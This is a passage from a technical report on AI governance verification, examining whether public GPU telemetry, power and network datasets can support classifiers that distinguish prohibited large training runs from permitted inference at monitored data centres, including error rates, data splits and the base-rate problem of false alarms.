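*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from the Korean company Lablup, shows why such records rarely become public. It describes a cluster of 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which Upstage used to pre-train Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. Sixty servers did the training and three were spares. Software on each server took readings every 30 seconds, including power, chip utilisation and traffic counters for the network between servers. Lablup analysed 55 days of these readings from the second half of 2025, along with 73 days of operating logs.

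For training workloads, this is close to what a classifier designer would want, a record of known work on known hardware lasting weeks. The report is also unusually open for an operator account, with plots that show dates, units and the code numbers of individual servers. During stable training, utilisation stayed above 99% except for brief dips about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, when the run saved a checkpoint (a copy of its progress) to shared storage.

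Lablup did not release the readings because, according to its data-availability statement, they contain proprietary information about the workload, and contractual and confidentiality constraints prevent publication. The raw data take up about 126 GB, roughly a third as much as the main table in Alibaba's public ASI trace, so their size did not prevent release. Upstage has published the model itself.

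Five organisations ran the cluster together under a government programme. To publish a description, they had to agree on a few dozen tables and plots. To release the full record, they would have had to accept whatever an outsider might later infer about the workload, the hardware's faults and the storage supplier's performance from hundreds of measurements. A laboratory training a frontier model would probably have even stronger reasons to withhold its record. Lablup notes that its published statistics are enough to reproduce its analyses, but a classifier needs the original sequence of readings.

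### Using descriptions without data

Operator accounts can supply starting assumptions, or priors, for a simulator. Interruptions are a good example, because three accounts give enough detail to compare them. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training. Dong and colleagues at Alibaba counted 40 crashes in a month, and Lablup itself identified 14 periods of downtime. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours and dividing by the number of interruptions gives similar rates:

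| Training run | GPUs | Period | Interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | About 51,000 |
| Alibaba job | 4,096 | One month | 40 | About 74,000 |
| Solar Open | 480 | 55 days | 14 | About 45,000 |

The three companies' figures may agree partly by luck, because the companies defined interruptions differently and Alibaba's cluster was newly installed. Still, to be realistic, a simulated run on 10,000 similar chips should probably stop every four to eight hours.

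Checkpoint intervals vary much more. Solar Open's were about 2.2 hours in the main phase of training, then 3.3 and 1.4 hours as the team moved to longer text sequences. Dong and colleagues describe a system that can save a checkpoint about every ten iterations. A simulator should therefore cover a wide range of intervals, and a classifier should not rely on a fixed interval.

Priors become a problem when researchers forget the source of those priors. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a study of reconfiguring optical networks, assumes that training traffic is bursty and highly predictable, and models a 7-billion-parameter language model on an ideal 400 Gb/s network. Testing a classifier on such a model would be as circular as testing it on simulated power, although the model is a sensible basis for designing a network.

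The accounts can also expose doubtful assumptions. Lablup's figures allow a rough estimate of how long one training step took. Each step processed 13,440 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or about 55 million tokens. Throughput was 4,267 tokens a second at one stage of tuning. This must be a figure per GPU, because a whole cluster that slow would need hours for each step. With 480 GPUs:

55,000,000 ÷ (480 × 4,267) ≈ 27 seconds

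At 5,500 tokens a second, which the team had reached on fewer servers, a step would take about 21 seconds. Steps of 21 or 27 seconds are far longer than the cycle of about one second that Kimpson and colleagues used in their power model. These estimates don't refute the model, because a run with more chips could finish each step sooner, and chips may exchange data many times within a step. But they are a reason to test any detector on cycles of up to about 30 seconds. Lablup's readings, taken every 30 seconds, would be too infrequent to follow either cycle.

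The size of checkpoint writes could also help a verifier recognise training. Each of the 60 servers wrote about 20 GB per checkpoint, or 1.2 TB in total. That matches 102 billion parameters at 12 bytes each, enough for a four-byte weight and two four-byte optimiser values. The finished model would need only about 0.2 TB at two bytes per weight. A serving cluster also reads a model from storage when it starts, but it would not obviously need to write six times the model's size every two hours. However, a service that stores KV caches might also write large amounts. To see these writes, a verifier would need a tap on the storage network, which both Meta and Lablup keep separate from the network that carries gradients.

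None of these uses produces an error rate, because the accounts do not include the recordings needed to calculate one. Operators also choose examples that illustrate engineering points. Dong and colleagues picked one of their largest jobs to explain crashes, and *LLMPrism* plots a single hour in which some switches slowed down. A classifier could be consistent with every published description and still fail often on ordinary days, which operators had no reason to describe.

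## What data were existing training-detection classifiers built on?

Operators have kept their detailed recordings private, so researchers had to make their own data to measure a training detector's error rate. For two of the three main detectors proposed for AI governance, researchers ran known programs on at most eight chips at a time and recorded measurements from the hardware. For the third, they simulated the power readings. None used a trace from a production cluster. The closest thing to labelled production data is an older dataset from a university supercomputer.

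### The MIT Supercloud challenge

The GPU part of MIT's TX-Gaia cluster has 224 servers with two NVIDIA V100s each. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) contains the cluster's scheduler logs, data from the building's power and cooling sensors, and readings from the GPUs that each job used. The GPU readings are 0.1 seconds apart, compared with 15 seconds in the Acme trace.

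*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs, which take up about 2 GB of a release of over 2 TB. The researchers created these jobs by running common neural networks on a production cluster and recording which network each job contained, so the jobs were not ordinary users' work.

They challenged other researchers to identify the network in each job, out of 26 possibilities, from 60 seconds of seven GPU readings such as utilisation, memory use and power. Their own best score, 93.02%, came from a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the examples. Its input was only 28 numbers per recording, measuring how much each reading varied and how each pair varied together. It reached that score on the middle 60 seconds of each job. On the first 60 seconds, no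 method scored above about 83%, perhaps because most programs begin by loading data in much the same way.

A verifier can't use this dataset to separate training from inference, because Tang and colleagues describe all the labelled jobs as training. In 2021 the team planned to add some inference jobs.

The 93% score may also be too high. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, and each GPU has its own recording with the same label. The challenge has over 17,000 recordings, or about five per job. Tang and colleagues used 80% of the recordings for fitting and 20% for testing, and they don't mention keeping each job's recordings together. If they assigned recordings at random, a test recording from a five-GPU job had a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one other recording from the same job in the fitting set. The classifier could then have labelled test recordings correctly by recognising the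 job instead of the network.

### Telemetry from nine types of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari's dataset for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026) includes inference as well as training. It contains 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of NVIDIA GPU ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 446 were ordinary training, 421 were disguised training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The paper gives inconsistent counts of distinct workloads, so the number of runs is a safer measure of the dataset's size.

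Software read nine of the chip's counters once a second, covering utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and data transfer between the chip and the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into 30-second windows, starting a new window every 15 seconds. They summarised each window with 166 numbers, such as average power, how strongly the readings repeat and how fast memory use grows. A random forest with 400 trees then labelled each window as training or not.

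The forest correctly classified 98.2% of windows from held-out runs. It mislabelled 3.06% of windows of inference or other non-training work as training.

The classifiers used patterns over time because the amount of calculation a program does per byte fetched from memory doesn't reliably identify training. This ratio is high for training, but it is also high for some other work. Rahman and Tajdari checked 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. Some prefill configurations matched training almost exactly. A classifier's false-alarm rate can therefore depend heavily on which inference programs its designers included.

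The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each over about 65 hours of recording, so start-up makes up a noticeable share of the data. Some of the 166 numbers measure how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds, which a verifier who began measuring in the middle of a month-long run would never see. One reading a second is too slow to follow a training cycle of about a second, so the classifier must rely on slower patterns. Nobody has shown that those patterns look the same weeks into a large run as they do in the first few minutes.

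Every run used at most eight GPUs in a single server. Rahman and Tajdari also say they didn't include serving many users at once. This omission could matter a great deal, because the pattern of request arrivals affected power more than any other setting in the LLM-PowerTrace recordings. The 3.06% figure is therefore weak evidence about a busy public service.

On one desktop computer, they compared the chip's own power readings with a meter at the wall socket. For ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported, so the chip's readings seem accurate when nobody tampers with them. They released the classifier and the programs but don't mention releasing the recordings, so another team could repeat the runs but not check the original data.

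### Current from a single H200

Gargiulo and Kulp (September 2026) measured from outside the chip, using a probe that a verifier could own, placed on the chip's power cable. Their 930 ordinary recordings last five seconds each, or about 78 minutes in total. For each of seventeen language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. The other 250 are of a chip doing non-AI work or sitting idle. Their random forest first classifies the work as AI or non-AI, and then classifies AI work as training or inference. It labelled 97% of recordings correctly when tested on language models it was not trained on.

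Macro-F1, a second score that weights the three classes equally, was slightly lower, at 0.955. More than half of the recordings are of training, so the lower score suggests that the forest did somewhat worse on the two smaller classes, inference and non-AI work, which determine how often a detector raises a false alarm.

Each model's inference and training recordings have the same batch size and sequence length, so the forest could not succeed just by detecting a heavier load. But this matching narrows the inference class to repeated prefill-style passes over 512-token sequences, with no decoding. Prefill is probably the harder phase to tell from training, so leaving out decode may not have raised the score, but the test covers only one of the two phases of language-model serving.

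Gargiulo and Kulp also ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, the most distinctive part of training. Short windows from large runs may not contain one. If each step lasts 27 seconds, as one estimate from the Solar Open figures suggests, only about a fifth of five-second windows would contain a brief update. In the rest, the classifier would have to recognise training from the forward and backward passes alone.

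Gargiulo and Kulp released their recordings, which allowed Kimpson (November 2026) to check their result. Kimpson refitted their classifier to the same data, using 25 features instead of 30 and about 200,000 readings a second instead of 10 million. Accuracy was 90.8%. The lower sampling rate probably explains only a small part of the difference from the original result, since Gargiulo and Kulp still reached about 95% at a similar rate.

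Kimpson then tried the refitted classifier on new recordings, also from an H200. They came from a 23.4-hour dataset that he had built around one small model of 168 million parameters to test a check against recorded permitted work. He fitted one version of the classifier to Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings alone, and another to those plus their recordings of disguised training. Both versions flagged all of the ordinary training and none of the decode, but the first flagged 2.4% of prefill windows as training and the second flagged 100%. All 170 prefill windows came from a single run, so this counts as one failure. Kimpson could not have foreseen it from the 97% score on unseen models.

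### Why the split matters more than the score

The scores in these studies are hard to compare because the researchers held out different kinds of data for testing. The less the test examples have in common with the data used to fit a classifier, the better a verifier can judge from the score how the classifier would perform on hardware and programs that nobody has recorded yet.

| Held out | What the fitting set may still share with the test | Result |
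|---|---|---|
| Windows | The same run, program and chip | Not used in the governance studies' main results |
| Runs | The same program on the same type of chip | 98.2% (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| Models or workloads | The same type of chip and software | 97% (Gargiulo and Kulp); 97.6% (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| Types of device | The same program on another type of chip | 99.8–100% (Rahman and Tajdari) |

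Splitting by window is the weakest test. Rahman and Tajdari's neighbouring windows overlap by half. If they had held out a fifth of the windows at random, about 96% of the test windows would have shared half their readings with at least one window in the fitting set. They avoided this by keeping all windows from each run on the same side of the split.

Splitting by run removes the overlap, but the training set may still contain other runs of the same program. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by holding out whole models. With a random split of their recordings, a typical test example would have had seven or eight near-copies in the training set.

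Rahman and Tajdari also held out one workload at a time and got an average of 97.6%. This is close to their 98.2% for held-out runs, which suggests that the classifier wasn't just recognising familiar programs. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 98.2% covers nearly all of their runs, including disguised training, while the 97.6% covers only ordinary work.

For the device test, the classifier was fitted to data from eight types of GPU and tested on the ninth, with each type held out in turn. It was perfect on eight of the nine types and scored 99.8% on the B200 (99.4% according to the paper's text). These scores are higher than the one for held-out runs, even though an unfamiliar chip should make the task harder. This is probably because the device test covered only ordinary work and many of the same programs had also run on the other GPUs. The result is good evidence that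 training looks similar on different NVIDIA chips, but weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on new programs.

The variety of chips in the fitting set also mattered. Classifiers fitted to a single consumer GPU often got fewer than half of the windows right on data-centre GPUs. Neither study reports a test that combined a new program with a new type of chip, although an inspector at an unfamiliar site could easily face both.

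An average over held-out workloads can also hide a complete failure on one of them. A classifier that got 49 equally common workloads entirely right and a fiftieth entirely wrong would score 98%. If the fiftieth were an operator's main service, that operator would get constant false alarms. Kimpson's prefill result is a small example. Reporting the worst result for any held-out workload along with the average would help.

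### Simulated power at a facility's meter

None of these single-server recordings can substitute for readings from a facility's power meter. When Kimpson and colleagues (October 2026) measured training on one A100, the chip's power draw changed by only a few watts out of about 370 during each iteration, because a single chip has no communication phase. In a large run, power may fall by about 30% during that phase.

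Measurements on that scale exist but are proprietary. Ko and Zhu (2025) faced the same problem in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, when they studied whether AI data centres could set off oscillations in the electricity grid. They instead built a mathematical model of training power, using numbers from published chip measurements and reports of grid disturbances. They did not model inference, which they expected to be intermittent and much smaller.

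Kimpson and colleagues adopted this training model and added a slow drift in the iteration cadence, because an overheating or faulty chip can slow a whole run for hours. They wrote the inference model themselves. In each simulated facility, one large job accounts for 90% of peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is either training or inference, and the detector must tell which from five minutes of readings taken 20 times a second.

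An obvious approach is to look for a sharp peak at one frequency, but drift smears the peak out. With a drift of only 0.1 cycles a second, detection by a test of this kind fell from 98% to 59%. Kimpson and colleagues' detector follows the peak as it moves, using a technique from sonar called Viterbi tracking:

1. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
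3. It gives each frequency a contrast, which is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
4. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains the contrast of every frequency it visits and loses one point for each step it takes to a neighbouring frequency.
5. It divides the best path's total by 36. If the result is above a threshold, it reports training.

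Suppose the training cycle always makes one frequency 7.4 times as strong as the median, which is a contrast of 2. If that frequency never changes, the score is 2. If it shifts by one step between each frame and the next, the path loses 35 points and the score is (72 − 35) / 36 ≈ 1.03. The tracker would detect both, because the threshold was about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues plot an example of inference in which the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold.

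With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the tracker detected all of the simulated training runs when the drift was 0.4 cycles a second or less, and 96% at the largest drift tested. Each result comes from 200 simulated traces of each class. The threshold was chosen so that at most two of the 200 inference traces would exceed it. At a real facility, the same threshold could produce a very different false-alarm rate if real inference traces differ from the simulated ones.

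Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their inference model against measured traces. They deliberately gave the simulated inference larger fluctuations than many independent servers would produce together, which makes the test harder. But decode has no regular rhythm in their model, which favours the tracker.

In one test, researchers built three classifiers from wider sets of features, and all three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. They then gave the classifiers five other simulated loads that were not training, including inference requests arriving in a regular cycle, a repetitive non-AI calculation and a power controller switching up and down. Each classifier labelled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. The researchers made some of the loads by adjusting their model of training, which partly explains the result.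 Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust a perfect score on a dataset with only two classes.

Real hardware can also produce such rhythms. On the A100, the chip's power management added an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varied. This may be less of a problem at a large site, where the oscillations from separate chips would drift out of step and partly cancel. Kimpson and colleagues add that permitted inference can be periodic too, because batch inference and prefill-only servers may repeat a cycle much like training's.

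All three governance studies also found that disguised training lowered detection in some tests.

A first test of the tracker on real recordings may already be possible. Vercellino and colleagues' public data include fine-tuning on up to 64 chips, recorded at ten readings a second, and the tracker needs only two readings a second. However, the readings come from the chips' own sensors, which may average the power over time. In the simulations, averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, so if the tracker failed on these recordings, it would be hard to tell whether the tracker or the sensors caused the failure. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many GPUs with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

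### How the datasets compare

| Dataset | Real or simulated | Chips | Source of labels | Inference examples | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud challenge (Tang and colleagues) | Real | V100s in a cluster of 448 | The team ran the jobs | None | Yes |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Real | Up to eight at once, of nine types | The researchers ran the programs | Many models, but not serving many users at once | Classifier and programs |
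| Gargiulo and Kulp | Real | One H200 | The researchers ran the programs | Prefill-style passes only | Yes |
| Kimpson | Real | One H200 | The researcher ran the programs | Prefill and decode with one small model | Yes |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated | None | Settings of the simulator | The researchers' own model of serving | Simulator code |

The labels are the best feature of these datasets, because none of them relies on what an operator reported or on a guess from the readings. The weakest part is inference, which is missing, narrow or untested against real services in every dataset, while most include several forms of training. The detection rates are therefore better supported than the false-alarm rates, at least for small runs.

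The teams could easily have filled part of this gap by replaying a public request trace on an eight-GPU server, which would have added inference with realistic arrival times and prompt lengths. The Azure, BurstGPT and Mooncake traces were all public before the first of the governance studies appeared, but none of the teams reports using them this way.

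## Do the public traces represent frontier training and serving?

A dataset represents a monitored site if it covers the work the site will run, under the conditions there, as recorded by the verifier's own instrument. Even a very large dataset can fail to meet these criteria. Alibaba's ASI trace covers 155,410 GPUs, but its public readings are hourly averages, and an inspector with a clamp on a power cable would have nothing to compare with them. By contrast, Kimpson fitted a classifier on the same H200 that it later monitored, which he calls the most favourable case for learning from labelled examples. An inspector could rarely do this at a rival's data centre.

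Two recordings of the same chip's power can also differ because of the sensor. Wang and colleagues warn that the built-in sensors of A100s and H100s sample only part of the time and may average their readings, which shrinks short spikes. A meter on the supply cable distorts readings in other ways. The table below therefore lists a chip's own power readings as telemetry and puts power measured outside the chip in a separate column.

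### Coverage by workload

"Production data" means recordings of work that people needed done, and "controlled run" means work that researchers launched so they could measure it. No public recording of a current frontier run appears to exist, so the first row shows the closest substitutes.

| Workload | Request log | Scheduler log | Chip telemetry | Power outside the chip | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
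| Frontier pre-training | Not applicable | Production data, 2023 | Production data, 2023, no documented link to jobs | Production data, 2023, no documented link to jobs; simulation | Production data, 2,000 chips; controlled run, 4,096 chips |
| Reinforcement-learning post-training | Nothing found | Nothing found | Controlled run, summaries only | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Fine-tuning | Not applicable | Production data | Production data, hourly; controlled run, every 0.1 seconds | Controlled run, one chip | Controlled run, small training jobs |
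| Interactive serving on one machine | Production data | Production data | Production data, hourly; controlled run, every 0.1 seconds | Controlled run, one chip | Controlled run, links inside the machine |
| Serving spread over many machines | Production data | Production data, no separate label | Production data, hourly; small controlled runs | Nothing found | Controlled run; simulation |
| Large offline inference jobs | Nothing found | Production data | Production data, hourly | Nothing found | Nothing found |

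The evidence in the first row is weaker than it looks. Its scheduler and telemetry data come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2023 clusters, and ASI leaves out the pre-training of the largest models. A group of large cloud companies published a power profile of large-scale training, but Vercellino and colleagues found it of limited use because the companies normalised it and showed only a few minutes. The profile shows the shape of the power swings but not their size in megawatts, and it is too short to show how often a run stops.

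All eight "nothing found" cells are in the rows for reinforcement learning, serving over many machines, and offline inference. Five of them are in the last two columns, which cover the signals a verifier could record with its own equipment.

An AI developer's site would also run a lot of work that nobody writes up. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that development, as opposed to the final runs, took 82.2% of all GPU-hours for Olmo 3, an open family of language models, and more than 91% in the post-training stages. Developers spent this time testing data recipes, reward functions and training settings. Most controlled recordings show a run configured in advance, so they are a poor guide to a cluster full of experiments. Many of those experiments would be small enough for an agreement to permit, and a classifier would have to avoid flagging them.

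### Why the missing workloads matter more than extra easy ones

Suppose a detector scores each site on how regular its power use is. Chat services score between 0.2 and 0.7, and large training runs score between 1.5 and 2.5. Any threshold between 0.7 and 1.5 separates the two groups perfectly, so more recordings of chat would not help choose between 0.8 and 1.4. A few recordings of batch inference could show which threshold is better. If they scored around 1.1, a threshold of 0.8 would wrongly flag all of them as training, while a threshold of 1.4 would flag none.

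Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because a single run both generates answers and trains on them. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, measured GPU power during such runs at NVIDIA, using models of about 30 and 49 billion parameters on up to 80 H100s. Each update also includes two shorter stages. Before training, the chips calculate the model's probability for each token of the finished answers. This takes only forward passes, so it should look much like prefill. After training, the new weights go to the software that generates the next answers.

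A power meter's readings would depend on how the operator assigns these stages to chips. The last column below is inferred from the schedules, since nobody has published meter readings of such a run.

| Layout | How the chips work | What a site meter would probably record |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chips | All chips generate, then all train | The whole run switching between serving-like and training-like power |
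| Separate groups, taking turns | One group waits while the other works, but still draws power | Two opposite swings that partly cancel |
| Separate groups, working at once | Training uses answers generated earlier | A training signal on top of continuous serving |

Most of the energy may go into generation. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that turning Olmo 3 32B into a reasoning model took 17 times as much data-centre energy as making the instruction-tuned version, largely because of the answers it had to generate. The timing is also irregular. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that a few very long answers, close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens, held up the rest of the process, and that adding more chips for generation did not fully solve this. A detector that searches for a cycle of about a second could find one during the training stage but not for most of the run.

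Some versions of reinforcement learning may produce a distinctive pattern of activity. In one schedule that Sharma and colleagues tested, the generating chips pause in the middle of their answers, load the new weights, recompute the KV caches of all unfinished answers, and continue. Every generating chip should therefore do a burst of prefill at about the same time after each update. An ordinary chat service has no obvious reason to do this. These synchronized bursts would be useful to look for, but there is no public trace to test this on.

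Network traffic is similarly ambiguous. Mooncake's transfer software moves KV caches between prefill and decode machines, loads model weights, and connects the parts of a reinforcement-learning system, according to Zhang's July 2026 talk *Disaggregated Architecture for LLM Inference*. A verifier therefore could not treat its presence as evidence of either training or serving. The transfer sizes do not help much. Zhang gives about 40 GB for the KV cache of a 128,000-token prompt on Llama 3 70B. The model's weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 GB, as much as three or four such caches. At the 87 GB a second that the Mooncake team measured on four network links, the cache would take about half a second to send and the weights 1.6 seconds. The destinations are a more promising difference, because new weights have to reach every copy of the model after each update, whereas a KV cache normally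 goes where one request needs it.

Serving across many machines has better logs than reinforcement learning but almost no physical measurements. Researchers have begun to combine public logs with power readings. Wang and colleagues did so on a small scale, running Qwen3-32B on H200s with prefill and decode on separate chips and taking request lengths from the Mooncake and Azure traces. But each instance had only one GPU, so it did not need to exchange data with other GPUs at every layer. Those exchanges might give a large serving cluster a rhythm resembling that of training.

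Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) includes 30-minute power measurements of training with the experts on different chips, but there are no matching measurements of serving. The study also reports average power from only the highest 10% of samples, to exclude evaluations and checkpoints. This is sensible for estimating the power of steady training, but a classifier would also have to handle the other 90% of samples.

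The only production evidence on offline inference traffic is Li and colleagues' plot of how fast ASI's servers sent and received data. Servers running only training had the highest rates, above those running only offline inference. This is encouraging, but Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training jobs that split large models across servers. An offline inference job that did the same might have much higher rates than is typical in ASI.

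### How quickly the data go out of date

The coding traces show how much serving can change in a few years. The median call in SemiAnalysis' recent set of coding-agent sessions has about 56 times as many input tokens as the average request in an Azure coding trace from 2024 or earlier. This comparison mixes a median with an average, and the two services may do different jobs. Zhang describes the same shift from short, single questions to agents with long inputs and many turns, and reports that total daily use grew from 100 billion tokens in 2024 to 50 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in early 2026. Zhang does not specify which country or companies these figures cover, so they are better evidence that use is growing than of exactly how fast.

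Change is also visible within a single trace. During ASI's six months, the daily average number of GPUs serving models with separate prefill and decode rose from 1,041 to 3,841. Zhang now calls this separation necessary. A classifier fitted to the first month of ASI would have had little data on this design.

Scheduler logs are harder to compare over time, because logs from different years also come from different companies. The median job lasted 23 minutes in Alibaba's 2020 trace and five hours in ASI, and the average request rose from 2.6 GPUs to 11. Job durations don't rise steadily across the traces, however, since the median in the Shanghai laboratory's 2023 trace was only two minutes. Differences between operators can evidently be larger than changes over several years.

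New chips also change the signals, sometimes in ways that may help the verifier. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning iterations were shorter and more regular on H100s and H200s than on earlier chips, with higher power draw and steeper changes in it. Power draw during serving was smoother on newer chips. If both trends continue, training and serving may become easier to tell apart by their power draw.

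Energy saving could have the opposite effect. Sharma and colleagues cut GPU energy per training token by 28% in one H100 set-up by lowering the chips' clock speeds separately for generation and training, while throughput fell by only 0.4%. In an example with shared chips, power fell in every stage, but most in training and in the probability calculation before it. An operator might adopt such settings just to reduce its electricity bill, and recordings made at default speeds would then no longer match how its chips behave.

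Power smoothing is a more serious problem because it is meant to remove the swings that a power-based detector looks for. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of how to reduce these swings, uses a software method as a baseline. When one GPU saves a checkpoint and its power drops, the others run filler calculations to keep total power near its normal level. The demonstration used only two GPUs, so it does not show how common the method is at large sites.

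A site could also smooth its power draw with batteries or other energy storage. Kimpson and colleagues explain that storage between the chips and the meter could discharge during each computing phase and recharge during each communication phase, so the meter would record a flat line. This would not slow training, and an operator might install the storage only to protect the electricity grid. Placing the meter between the chips and the storage would recover the signal. A dataset therefore needs to record what equipment was between the chips and the meter, and a classifier tested at a site without smoothing would need to be tested again at a site with it.

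Researchers keep using old data because replacements are scarce. *ATLAS*, a 2026 benchmark for scheduling methods, uses Alibaba's trace from the summer of 2020. Ansari cites 95% accuracy for workload classification, a figure that comes from the MIT Supercloud data. That data was recorded on V100s, which are three generations older than the B200.

### The gap in scale

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) puts 1,000 H100s at 1% of the leading cluster at the end of 2024, which implies a cluster equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The Shanghai laboratory's 4,704 A100s can be put on the same scale. Wang and colleagues list 312 trillion operations a second for an A100 and 989 trillion for an H100 in a common 16-bit format:

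4,704 × 312 ÷ 989 ≈ 1,480 H100s

The laboratory's two clusters together therefore had about 1.5% of the leading cluster's computing power. Vercellino and colleagues published the largest public power recordings of a single training job, which ran on 64 H100s, or about 0.064% of the leading cluster's computing power. The leading cluster in these comparisons is now two years old, so the gap has probably widened.

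Only ASI seems to have more GPUs than that leading cluster, but it is a shared fleet with many types of chip, and its largest generative-AI job used just over 2,000 high-end GPUs. Its serving data also lean towards small models. Over one month of serving Qwen models, those with up to 30 billion parameters used 60.9% of the GPU-hours, and those with over 100 billion used 4.1%. Li and colleagues explain that departments prefer small models because they cost less and perform well enough after fine-tuning. A laboratory selling access to its best model would probably have a very different mix.

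### What publishers remove, and who publishes

Publishers remove details to protect customers and trade secrets, and they tend to remove the same ones:

| Detail | Example of its removal | What a classifier designer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | The Azure and Mooncake traces do not name the model | The size of the KV caches and the likely number of chips |
| Absolute scale | Moonshot published a sample of its requests | The real load on the cluster |
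| Customer identity | Azure's rows have no customer code | A way to test on customers left out of the fitting |
| Fine timing | Alibaba took readings every 20 seconds but released hourly ones | Any pattern shorter than an hour |
| Topology | The Shanghai laboratory's job records give the number of servers, not which ones | A way to match jobs to a meter |

Alibaba also reduced ASI's job priorities to two levels, and Alibaba Cloud obscured sensitive information in the Lingjun data. Each decision is reasonable, and some publishers keep details that others drop. The Chutes trace, for example, has anonymous customer codes. But together, the losses make the traces less useful for a classifier, because most of these details help connect a job to the physical signal it produced. Dong and colleagues, comparing public data on training, described the coverage of the Shanghai and Alibaba traces as "job-level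 observations".

The publishers are also self-selected. No public trace appears to come from the clusters on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI train their largest models. Vercellino and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies treat facility loads as business-sensitive, while companies that rent out data-centre space often cannot see what each rack or server is using. Companies that do publish usually have an engineering result to present. ASI came with a paper about recovering idle GPUs, and a company whose GPUs were rarely idle would have less reason to write one. ASI's very low utilisation in online serving may therefore be unusual.

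Even the existence of most large clusters is poorly documented. Epoch AI estimates that its dataset covers 10–20% of the world's GPU-cluster computing power as of early 2025. The share covered is 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple. The dataset covers less than 4% of TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, and about 2% of the NVIDIA chips made for sale in China. It records basic facts such as the number of chips, which are much less sensitive than a power recording.

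Using public data for governance may reduce its supply. Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, in response to reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. Many of the most detailed traces come from Chinese organisations, including Alibaba, Moonshot and the Shanghai laboratory, which published them to help engineers. If inspectors used such traces as evidence against the companies or countries that released them, future traces might be less detailed or never appear.

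### Reasons the data may still transfer

Training has physical features that do not depend on who runs it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it during inference, on any chip. Gargiulo and Kulp also list the optimiser update, which has its own electrical signature. These regularities probably explain why classifiers fitted to data from several GPU types did well on a type that was not in that data.

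Some evidence from production also supports the idea that power draw rises and falls together across many training chips but not across serving chips, at a scale far beyond a single server. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of power capacity spare, because its power peaks were large and synchronised, while inference left about 21%.

Public logs can also make controlled tests more realistic. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula for power in disaggregated serving once, then applied it to several arrangements of chips and to request lengths from two public traces. Its predictions closely matched the measurements. A researcher testing a detector could likewise run work on real machines with a job mix similar to ASI's and arrival times similar to Chutes's, then add a training run.

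These arguments are stronger for detecting pre-training than for avoiding false alarms. A training step necessarily differs from a forward pass for physical reasons, but a permitted job, such as a large batch job, might still repeat forward passes in a regular cycle. The difference is also of little help with reinforcement learning that uses separate groups of chips, because the generating group does no backward passes.

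## How accurate must a treaty-grade classifier be, and how much data would prove it?

False alarms matter more when violations are rare, because nearly every site a verifier monitors is then compliant and could be wrongly accused. No AI agreement has set a limit on false alarms or a minimum detection rate. Negotiators could derive both from how often they expect cheating and what they would do after an alarm.

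### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres, and one of them hides a prohibited training run in a given month. The verifier runs a classifier on each site once a month. The classifier detects 95% of prohibited runs and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. In an average month it would raise 0.95 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be genuine.

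Bayes' rule gives the answer for any set of rates. If b is the base rate (the share of sites in violation), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

chance that an alarm is genuine = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

In the example, this is 0.95 × 0.001 ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999), or about 8.7%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Prior suspicion matters just as much. If the verifier already believed there was a 10% chance that a site was cheating, perhaps because of a whistleblower, an alarm from the original classifier would be 91% likely to be genuine.

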